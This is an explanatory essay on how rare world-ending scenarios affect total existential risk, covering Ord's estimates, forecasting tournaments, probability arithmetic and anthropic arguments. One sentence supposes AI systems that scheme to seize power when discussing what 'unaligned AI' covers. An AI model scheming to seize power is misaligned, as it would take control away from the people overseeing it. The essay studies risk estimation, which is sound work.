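# Whether a rare world-ending scenario is good or bad for reducing existential risk

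## What does it mean to call a world-ending scenario rare, and to ask whether that is good or bad?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Human extinction is the clearest example. Researchers study many possible causes, including asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI), and they think some are far less likely than others. A low probability is usually good news, but people also treat it as a reason to stop working on a danger or to tolerate it, and those conclusions need separate arguments.

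The definition deliberately covers more than extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In each case humanity survives but loses most of what its future might have held. Greaves also counts extinction only if it is premature, since the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. Not everyone agrees that early extinction would be so terrible. This is less clear on moral views that count only effects on particular people, and a few writers think other animals would be better off without humans. People who debate rare dangers mostly take the badness for granted and argue about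 the probabilities.

A scenario is a description of one way an existential catastrophe could happen. The total risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe happens in a stated period. The survival probability is one minus the total risk. Each danger also has its own survival probability, which is the probability that it does not strike during the period. Humanity survives the period only if it escapes every danger.

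### Ord's table of 2020

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of the main sources over the next hundred years. He assumed that humanity would recognize the dangers and do something about them. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said which way the risk from each of four sources had moved, but gave no new figures.

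| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate in 2020 | His revision in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Other dangers of human making | 1 in 50 | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | no clear direction |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 | – |
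| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 | no clear direction |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | – |

Ord thought climate risk had fallen because the worst cases had become less likely. Emissions were no longer following the most extreme of the standard projections, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes, some raising the risk and others lowering it. None of these changes moved his estimates far, because he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten.

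Ord asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude, and wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly confident and thought the estimates might warrant uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude. An estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low, because a probability can't exceed 1. An estimate of 1 in a million could be off by that much in either direction.

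### What makes a scenario rare

An asteroid strike, at 1 in a million per century, is rare in absolute terms. Nuclear war, at 1 in 1,000 on Ord's figures, is rare only relative to other risks such as unaligned AI, which is a hundred times likelier to cause an existential catastrophe. Few people would board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. Relative rarity can also change when the danger itself does not. If the risk from AI doubled, nuclear war would be rarer by comparison but just as likely.

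Both senses depend on the period. Eevee and Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separate the risk per unit of time, say a century, from the cumulative risk over many such units. If the risk per century is r and stays the same for N centuries, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − r)^N

With Ord's asteroid figure, r is one millionth. The formula then gives a probability of about 1% over 10,000 centuries and about 63% over a million centuries, so a danger that is negligible within a human lifetime is more likely than not over geological time. A constant rate is a poor assumption for dangers from new technology, because the risk may be concentrated in a few decades, and a "per century" figure then leaves out most of the important information about timing.

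How rare a scenario seems also depends on how broadly it is defined, so a comparison of two scenarios is reliable only if their definitions are similarly broad. Ord's "other dangers of human making", at 1 in 50, combines dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If those five shared the risk equally, each would be about 1 in 250, but listing them separately would not make the world any safer. MichaelA raises a similar problem about "unaligned AI". It is unclear whether the 1 in 10 estimate covers only systems that scheme to seize power, or also systems that make disastrous mistakes or that obey a malicious owner.

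### Newer estimates

The fullest later set of numbers comes from a tournament with 169 participants that ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The overall results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for disease are in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The figures are medians for the period up to 2100, and the expert figures for AI and disease come from specialists in each field.

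| Extinction by 2100 from | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The two groups rank these dangers in the same order but give them very different probabilities. Their estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of a hundred, and the superforecasters' estimate for them equals the experts' estimate for natural diseases. Whether extinction by an engineered disease counts as rare therefore depends on which group one believes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate on 38 nearer-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track record so far does not show which group to believe. There is also little history to check the estimates against.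 ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that anything that could kill everyone is either an event of very low probability historically or one with no precedent.

For AI, the answers depend even more on who is asked. In 2023, researchers asked 1,321 AI specialists how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was fairly stable when the wording changed. It was 5% for three of the four versions of the question and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience a similar question before it began, the mean was 50.5%, though people who attend such an event are presumably not a representative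 sample.

The newest forecasts concern a lesser disaster. In May and June 2026, a standing panel forecast the probability of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Such an event could well be a recoverable catastrophe, one that does great damage but leaves a civilisation able to continue, so these forecasts are not directly comparable with Ord's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the same experts put the probability of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15% by 2100. The same event can therefore look very rare or fairly likely, depending on the end date and the assumed pace of AI progress.

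Old estimates of extinction risk are still in use. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the two threats that could end humanity this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission took its odds for AI from the 2022 tournament. That tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI figures are probably the most dated. For contrast, Anderson cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

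### The questions inside "good or bad"

The Lancet commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off its list. It accepted that either could in theory cause extinction, but judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100. Anderson comments, "So that's good news." Perhaps it is, but the remark treats several different questions about a rare scenario as one.

- Does it add to the total risk? This is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer depends on the other dangers as well.
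- Is its rarity good news? That depends on what one expected before. Ord points out that some risks fall because people act, as when countries cut their emissions, while in other cases scientists discover that the risk was lower all along.
- Can people ignore it? The commission in effect did so with asteroids. Its two extinction threats stayed on the list although their probability is also low. In an accompanying editorial, as Common Dreams reported in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), the journal weighed that low likelihood against a harm it called an apocalypse.
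- Is work on it well spent? Here the size of the danger is only half the matter. The other half is its addressability, meaning how many percentage points a given budget takes off it. Ord's table has no column for that, and MichaelA warns for this reason against reading career or donation advice straight off it.
- Can people tolerate it? Someone decides whether to run a radical experiment or to bring soil back from another planet. Whether they may impose a tiny chance of catastrophe on everybody else is a moral question, and a small number does not answer it alone.

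The answers can point in different directions for the same danger. Asteroids are among the rarest dangers Ord considered, yet Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect them saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. Eevee and Thorstad think such estimates are too favourable by many orders of magnitude. But nobody in that dispute concludes from the rarity of asteroids alone that looking for them was a waste.

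### Absolute and relative reductions

Much disagreement about rare dangers comes from two ways of describing a cut in risk. A relative reduction removes a share of the risk, so cutting a 20% risk by a tenth leaves 18%. An absolute reduction subtracts percentage points, so cutting the same risk by one point leaves 19%. "A 10% reduction" could therefore mean a fall from 20% to either 18% or 10%. The two are easy to confuse; the post by Eevee and Thorstad that explains the distinction at first gave 18% for both, until a reader pointed out the error.

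When a danger is rare, a large relative reduction in risk can be a tiny absolute one. If the risk from asteroids is 0.0001%, halving it is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of only 0.00005 percentage points. Both figures are correct, so someone can choose whichever makes the work look impressive or pointless.

The choice of period makes the confusion worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if humanity could otherwise last a billion years, with more than 10^16 lives still to come, then reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. His multiplication is right, but Eevee and Thorstad object that his figure is an absolute cut in the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. If every century carries the same risk, even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long requires a risk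 per century below two in a million, and many people in the effective altruism movement put the present risk above 10%. The tiny absolute cut therefore requires an enormous relative cut in the risk of each century.

One reader, Dan Keys, replied that the result depends on the constant rate. If humanity instead has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the full billion, then raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% achieves Bostrom's entire reduction. Thorstad answered that anyone who expects the risk to fall like that needs to argue for it. They disagree about how the risk will change over time, which the phrase "a millionth of one percentage point" doesn't specify.

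### Three invented dangers

Real estimates are too uncertain to show cleanly how risks combine, so it helps to have an invented case with fixed numbers. In one century, humanity faces three dangers, each of which would cause its extinction:

| Danger | Probability in the century |
|---|---|
| A | 20% |
| B | 2% |
| C | 0.1% |

The sizes are plausible. A is twice Ord's figure for unaligned AI, B matches his figure for "other dangers of human making", and C matches his figure for nuclear war. C is the rarest of the three, and B is rare only when compared with A.

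The three dangers, A, B and C, are also independent: the probability of each does not depend on whether the others strike, so the chance of surviving all three is the product of the chances of surviving each. Real dangers can be linked. Common Dreams reported that the Lancet commission counts designing bioweapons among the malicious uses of AI, and AI deploying nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could start.

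## How much does a rare scenario add to the total risk?

Adding up the three dangers in the example gives 20% + 2% + 0.1% = 22.1%, which is slightly too high for the total risk. In some possible futures both A and B would strike, and the sum counts those futures twice. Multiplying the survival probabilities avoids the problem, as long as the dangers are independent, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the total risk:

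total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of danger number i, and ∏ means "multiply these together for all the dangers". With only A and B, the survival probability is 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, so the total risk is 21.6%. Adding C multiplies the survival probability by 0.999, which lowers it to about 0.7832 and raises the total risk to about 21.68%. C has a probability of 0.1% but raises the total risk by only about 0.078 percentage points. The remaining 0.022 points correspond to futures in which A or B would have ended humanity anyway.

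An independent danger raises the total risk by its own probability times one minus the background risk, which is the risk from everything else. With a background risk of 21.6%, C adds 78.4% of its own probability to the total. With a background risk of 90%, it would add a tenth of its probability. The increase is always between zero and the danger's own probability.

For a list like Ord's, the correction is small. His estimates for the separate sources add up to 19.0%, but the total would be 17.8% if the sources were independent. His own estimate of the total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. These estimates are too rough for the differences between the three totals to matter much.

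Ord also uses the total to compare dangers. His rule, quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*, is that the importance of an existential risk is usually the amount it contributes to the total. This assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk* defends that assumption for most cases but gives two exceptions. A catastrophe that created suffering on an astronomical scale would be much worse than extinction, so a rare scenario of that kind matters more than its share of the total suggests. And a technology such as AI can add to the risk while also helping humanity reach its potential, a benefit that the total leaves out.

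### When dangers depend on one another

Even if nobody knows how the dangers are related, the total has limits. It can't be lower than the probability of the most likely danger or higher than the sum of all the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger). In the example, it ranges from 20%, if B and C occur only in futures where A also occurs, to 22.1%, if no two of them occur in the same future.

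Positive correlation, where dangers tend to strike in the same futures, lowers the total towards its lower limit. Suppose the great powers are equally likely to be hostile or friendly this century. If they are hostile, A has a probability of 35%, B 3.5% and C 0.2%. If they are friendly, A has a probability of 5%, B 0.5% and C zero. The averages are still 20%, 2% and 0.1%. But because the risk is concentrated in the hostile futures, the total from A and B is now 21.4%, and C adds less to it than before.

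| How C relates to A and B | What C adds to the total |
|---|---|
| It strikes only where A or B also strikes | nothing |
| All three are likelier when the great powers are hostile | 0.063 points |
| All three are independent | 0.078 points |
| It never strikes where A or B strikes | 0.1 points |

Correlation makes the total smaller in the table because the probability of each danger is held fixed. People usually bring up links between dangers as a reason for more worry, often because they have discovered that one danger *causes* another. In that case, the individual probabilities were too low to begin with.

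A rare scenario can add far more risk by making other dangers more likely than it does directly. Suppose C is a war that has a 10% chance of breaking out and, if it does, a 1% chance of killing everyone, which makes 0.1% overall, as before. Now suppose a war that humanity survives also raises the chance of A from 20% to 25%, perhaps because frightened governments take more risks. The war then adds about 0.56 points to the total, seven times as much as its direct effect, and a table of causes would list most of the increase under A. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for treating the dangers as nearly independent, and *The Precipice* is one of its examples. The assumption matters little for the sum, since the limits in the example are only about two points apart. The criticism has more force against the individual estimates, if the people who made them considered each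 danger in isolation.

### Which danger strikes first

Humanity can go extinct only once, so if A strikes in 2050, a C that would have struck in 2080 never happens. Medical statisticians routinely face the same problem, which they call competing risks, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer.

Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, distinguish two probabilities that a woman develops breast cancer before the age of 75. The "real-world" probability allows for her dying of something else first. The "hypothetical world" probability assumes that nothing else could kill her before 75. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* gives the example of a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with identical death rates from cancer. The 80-year-old is less likely to die of cancer because something else is more likely to kill them first.

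The 0.1% for danger C is a hypothetical-world probability. Its real-world probability depends on timing. If C can strike only after the danger from A and B has passed, it ends humanity in 0.078% of futures. If C comes before them, it does so in 0.1%. If all three threaten at a constant rate throughout the century, C's share is about 0.089%. The total risk is 21.68% in all three cases, so timing changes how much of the risk is attributed to each danger but not humanity's chance of survival.

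The right way to combine published estimates depends on which kind they are. Real-world probabilities already allow for pre-emption, so they add up exactly to the total. Hypothetical-world probabilities of independent dangers need the product formula. Putting real-world figures into that formula discounts them for pre-emption twice. The mistake matters little when every danger is small, but some people think the dangers are large. If two independent dangers each have a hypothetical-world probability of 80% and one comes first, the later one ends humanity in only 16% of futures. Someone who takes that 16% as the size of the later danger will badly underestimate it.

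### A thousand small dangers

One rare danger adds little, but there may be many of them. A thousand independent dangers, each with a probability of 0.01%, give a total risk of

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

which is close to Ord's estimate for unaligned AI. Added to A, B and C, they would raise the total from 21.7% to 29.1%, although none of them adds even 0.01 points. Anyone who dismissed them one at a time would miss all of it.

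The independence assumption matters much more here than it did for A, B and C. If nobody knows how the thousand dangers are related, their total risk could be anywhere between 0.01% and 10%. It would be 0.01% if they all struck in the same futures, for example because they were one scenario described a thousand ways. We can therefore infer very little from a long list of ways the world could end until someone has checked that the entries are distinct.

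*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made an arithmetic mistake. A tiny estimate is suspect if the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the estimate itself. The paper uses risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case.

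The effect grows with the number of scenarios. Suppose scientists have calculated a probability of one in a billion for each of a thousand scenarios, which adds up to one in a million. If each calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the true probability averages 1 in 1,000 when it is, then each scenario's probability rises to about one in a million. The total rises to about 0.1%, the same as danger C, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that a calculation is flawed.

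### When an extra danger could lower the total

An independent danger can't lower the total risk, because multiplying the probability of survival by a number below one never increases it. Dependence alone doesn't lower the risk either. If C strikes only where A would have struck, the total stays the same. Pre-empting A doesn't reduce the total, since humanity is destroyed either way.

For the total to fall, whatever brings the new danger must also prevent or replace something more probable. A technology might create danger C, at 0.1%, but cut A from 20% to 15%. The total would then drop from 21.6% to 16.8%. Any cut in A of more than 0.08 percentage points would lower the total. The rarity of C keeps the added risk small, but the benefit comes entirely from the cut in A. A technology with the same 0.1% danger and no effect on A would raise the total slightly.

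*Evidence* for an extra danger, however, can sometimes be reassuring. Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* considers unfriendly AI and the "great filter", a supposed obstacle that stops almost all life from spreading through space and so explains why the sky looks empty. The two are hard to combine because an AI that destroyed its makers might well spread through space itself, and we would expect to see some of these AIs. Miller assumes that at most one of the two threatens humanity, and concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly leave people more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

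Whether a second warning strengthens or weakens the case for danger depends on whether the two warnings share a source. If both come from the same pessimistic habit of thought, hearing both weakens the case for either danger, because they can't both be right and the habit is therefore unreliable. But suppose the evidence for each danger arises separately, turning up 90% of the time if that danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If "filter", "AI" and "neither" start out equally likely, finding evidence only for the filter leaves about a 10% chance of "neither". Finding evidence for both leaves about 5%, so the second warning makes it more likely that one of the dangers is real.

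### The "universal doomsday" model

All of these calculations used known probabilities. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out what happens when nobody knows them. They imagine a universe with a great many civilisations, each of which faces N independent threats early in its history. A civilisation that survives all of them becomes "long-lived", spreads through its galaxy and ends up with R times as many members as one that doesn't. R could be a million or a billion. The share of civilisations that become long-lived is the product of the shares that survive each threat:

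f = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

Nobody knows these shares, so the authors need a prior, meaning a set of beliefs held before looking at the evidence. They choose a uniform prior, under which the share of civilisations that survive each threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The average is 50%, so each extra threat halves a civilisation's chance of survival, which is 1/2^N for N threats.

Then comes the evidence, which is that we live in a civilisation that hasn't become long-lived yet. Gerig and colleagues treat each of us as a random pick from all the people who ever live in any civilisation. If many civilisations became long-lived, almost everyone would belong to a huge one and live late in its history, and our own position would be a strange coincidence. The probability of finding oneself in a position like ours is

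1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

With R at a million, this is about two in a million if half of all civilisations become long-lived, and about one half if only one in a million does. Our position is therefore evidence for a low f. When the logarithm of R is much larger than N, the chance that our own civilisation becomes long-lived falls to about N!/(ln R)^N. The exact formula gives these figures for R at a million:

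| Number of threats | Chance of long survival before the evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

This result looks grim, but it is milder than that of the traditional doomsday argument, which considers our civilisation alone and would cut a 50% chance of long survival to about one in a million. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) introduced the universal version in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. It treats our early position as evidence about civilisations in general, and about ours only as one of them. In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) objected to their formulation but accepted the conclusion for a choice between two theories, that all civilisations are short-lived or that all are long-lived. In the later joint paper, a prior that allows only those two possibilities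 gives the full traditional result.

The chance of long survival therefore depends heavily on the prior. Other versions of the model assume that exactly half of all civilisations survive each threat, but leave the number of threats unknown. If about three threats are expected and very large numbers are almost ruled out, the chance of long survival is about 2%. If the expected number is the same but the distribution has a fatter tail, so that dozens of threats remain conceivable, the chance is four in a million (for R at a billion). Before the evidence is taken into account, the two versions give almost the same chance of survival.

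The uniform prior also makes the model less informative about rare dangers. It sets the chance of surviving each threat at one half on average and gives substantial weight to the possibility that the threat wipes out nearly everyone, so the prospects fall quickly as N grows. Adding a threat known to spare 99.9% of civilisations would reduce the 7% in the table by only about a thousandth of its value, much as the product formula implies.

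Researchers, including the authors, also disagree about the random-pick reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, people reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who *might* have existed, which favours theories with more observers. In this model, the assumption cancels the doomsday effect exactly and restores the 1/2^N. *Apocalypse Now* (2016) denies that giving extra weight to well-populated universes avoids the doomsday effect. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) accept the assumption for the sake of argument and still get a pessimistic answer, because in their model successful civilisations fill space and leave less room for newcomers like us. A universe with many civilisations at our stage is then likely to be one where few of them go on to expand.

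Olson and Ord's correction divides the prior probability of each survival rate by that rate, and it applies separately to every independent danger that all civilisations must face. The correction changes nothing if we are certain that a danger is rare. But suppose someone is 99% sure that 99.9% of civilisations survive a danger, and thinks there is a 1% chance that only one in a hundred do. After the correction, the two possibilities are about equally likely. The same reasoning implies that the fastest practical spacecraft will be surprisingly slow, so Olson and Ord suggest that progress towards very fast ones would count against their pessimism about survival.

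## Is it good news to learn that a scenario is rarer than was thought?

Suppose new research rules out danger B, which has a probability of 2% in the invented example. The total risk might fall by almost 2 percentage points or not at all, depending on where B's probability goes. (C is small enough to leave out here.)

If A and B are independent, news about B doesn't change the probability of A, which stays at 20%. The total falls from 21.6% to 20%. It falls by 1.6 points rather than 2 because 0.4 points of B's original 2% covered cases where A happened too.

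Now suppose that at most one of the two can happen. The century then has three possible outcomes: survival at 78%, A at 20% and B at 2%. If we rule out B, the other two add up to only 98%, so we divide each by 0.98 to make them sum to 100%. Survival rises to 79.6% and A to 20.4%. The total risk falls from 22% to 20.4%, which is good news overall, even though A has become slightly more likely.

The news may also be no help at all. The 22% may come from evidence about how often catastrophes of any kind happen, and the split between A and B may be only a guess. In that case, if B turns out to be impossible, A has to account for the whole 22%.

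| How A and B are related | A after ruling out B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20%, as before | falls from 21.6% to 20% |
| At most one can happen | 20.4% | falls from 22% to 20.4% |
| Other evidence fixes the total | 22% | stays at 22% |

Most such news lowers the estimated probability of a danger without ruling it out, and the same reasoning then applies on a smaller scale. If B falls to 1%, the three totals become 20.8%, 21.2% and 22%.

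It is natural to assume that dangers are independent when they work through separate mechanisms and researchers have estimated them one at a time. For example, if astronomers find fewer large asteroids near the Earth's orbit than they expected, they learn nothing about engineered diseases.

Mutually exclusive outcomes are more typical of rival explanations, like Miller's pairing of unfriendly AI with the great filter. Real-world probabilities are also mutually exclusive because they count only the danger that happens first. If B would come before A, A's real-world probability is 19.6%, and ruling out B raises it to 20%. A itself is unchanged, but it can now happen in futures that B would have ended.

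A fixed total risk is less common, but some arguments produce one. *Apocalypse Now* uses doomsday reasoning to put the annual risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2%, without considering any particular scenario. At exactly 0.2% a year, the risk over a century would be about 18%. For people who accept that argument, learning that asteroid impacts are rarer than they thought isn't good news, because other dangers must then account for more of the same total.

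Extinction rates from fossils are similar because they combine all causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite a high estimate for mammals of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. If asteroids caused fewer of those extinctions than palaeontologists thought, other causes accounted for more of them.

The reason B is rarer can matter more than B itself. In the earlier example with the great powers, A and B were both much less likely if the powers were friendly. If people discover that B is rarer because the powers are friendly, B falls from 2% to 0.5%, but A also falls from 20% to 5%, and the total risk drops from 21.4% to 5.5%. If B is instead rarer because laboratories have abandoned its technology for the one behind A, the total risk may have gone up.

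### How far to trust a tiny probability

News that a scenario is extremely rare often comes from a scientific calculation, and the calculation may be wrong. Ord and colleagues turn this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and "sound" means that the argument behind the estimate has no serious flaw, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X | sound). Take the figures from the earlier example of a thousand scenarios: one in a billion for P(X | sound), and 1 in 1,000 for both P(unsound) and P(X | unsound). The second term, at one in a million, then makes up 99.9% of the result.

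If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, or even zero, the answer would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at a particle collider. Nobody can be nearly that sure that an argument contains no mistake.

How often are scientific arguments unsound? Ord and colleagues look at several kinds of evidence:

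- One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, because journals don't retract every flawed paper.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs, although lives depend on it.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

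They conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in a simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable". Long arguments give more opportunities for error. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

Arithmetic is only one source of error. In Ord and colleagues' fuller formula, the theory and the model also have to be good enough for the purpose:

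P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day didn't include radioactive decay, which generates heat inside the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

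The hardest number to choose is P(X | unsound), and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely, just as a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world doesn't make pencils dangerous. They reason that since there's no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. For a danger with a plausible mechanism, a reasonable starting point is the probability people gave it before they saw the argument.

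This limits how far a calculation can lower B's probability. Suppose B had a probability of 2%, and a new analysis puts it at one in a billion. If the analysis has a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case B goes back to 2%, B's probability is now about 0.02%. That is a hundred times lower than before, and a calculated figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ would have lowered it barely any further. With A still at 20%, the remaining risk from B raises the total only from 20% to 20.016%, but it is 200,000 times the figure the analysis gave.

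Extra uncertainty raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. With a middling estimate, it could just as well lower the probability as raise it. The correction is negligible for larger risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Another objection is that the doubt never goes away, because any further argument could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments still reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when both are unsound, the second term of the formula falls to one in a billion. The arguments have to be independent, because ten papers that rely on the same theory all fail if the theory is wrong.

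Ord and colleagues' reasoning also applies to their own argument, which could be wrong. Even if there's a 90% chance that they're mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they're right raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### What a record of survival can show

Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, which is evidence about natural dangers that requires no calculation about any particular mechanism. If the probability of natural extinction is μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). The chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million if μ is 1 in 14,000 (about 0.7% per century), and about one in ten if μ is 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% per century). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below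 the second. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

These upper limits cover all natural dangers together, including ones nobody has thought of, but they aren't estimates of the risk. Ruling out asteroids can lower the best estimate of the total risk without changing the upper limits, so a survival record of this kind only partly determines that estimate.

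We also can't learn much from the record about dangers our ancestors didn't face. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times the highest natural rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow. Some dangers are partly old and partly new. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes, Ord doesn't count naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk, because modern society has changed how diseases arise and spread.

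A more fundamental worry is that survivors will always find a past without human extinction, however dangerous the world is, because extinction would have left no one to observe it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it makes people underestimate some natural dangers.

The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues has a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given million-year period and a 10% chance that humanity survives if it does. Half of all histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption that humanity survives. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors contains an eruption, which is 5.5 times lower than the true 50%. The gap grows with the deadliness of the eruption, and survivors would never find an event that certainly kills everyone in their past. Ćirković and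 colleagues think this effect could distort estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces found on Earth.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. They considered cosmic catastrophes that would permanently sterilise a planet. For example, a microscopic black hole might swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of unusual matter, might convert everything it touches. If such catastrophes were common, some other planets in the solar system should have been destroyed, and we would still be here to see it. But the planets from Mercury to Neptune have survived for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers also see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Asteroid impacts and stellar explosions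 have been measured directly.

This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space itself that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. We couldn't see it happen elsewhere, because its light would reach us at the same time as the destruction.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Frequent vacuum decay would wipe out whole regions of space and leave fewer places where planets could form late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. To find how many, they multiplied the estimated rate of planet formation at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours. If τ were below 1.1 billion years,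 the chance would be less than 0.1%. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years, or less than one chance in ten million per century.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, pointed out that the formation date can't be used to limit the rate of cosmic catastrophes in general. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to last long enough for observers to evolve, so its formation date tells us nothing about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes in their first version, and the revised paper relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Their limit doesn't cover dangers that depend on human technology, such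 as nuclear war or engineered diseases.
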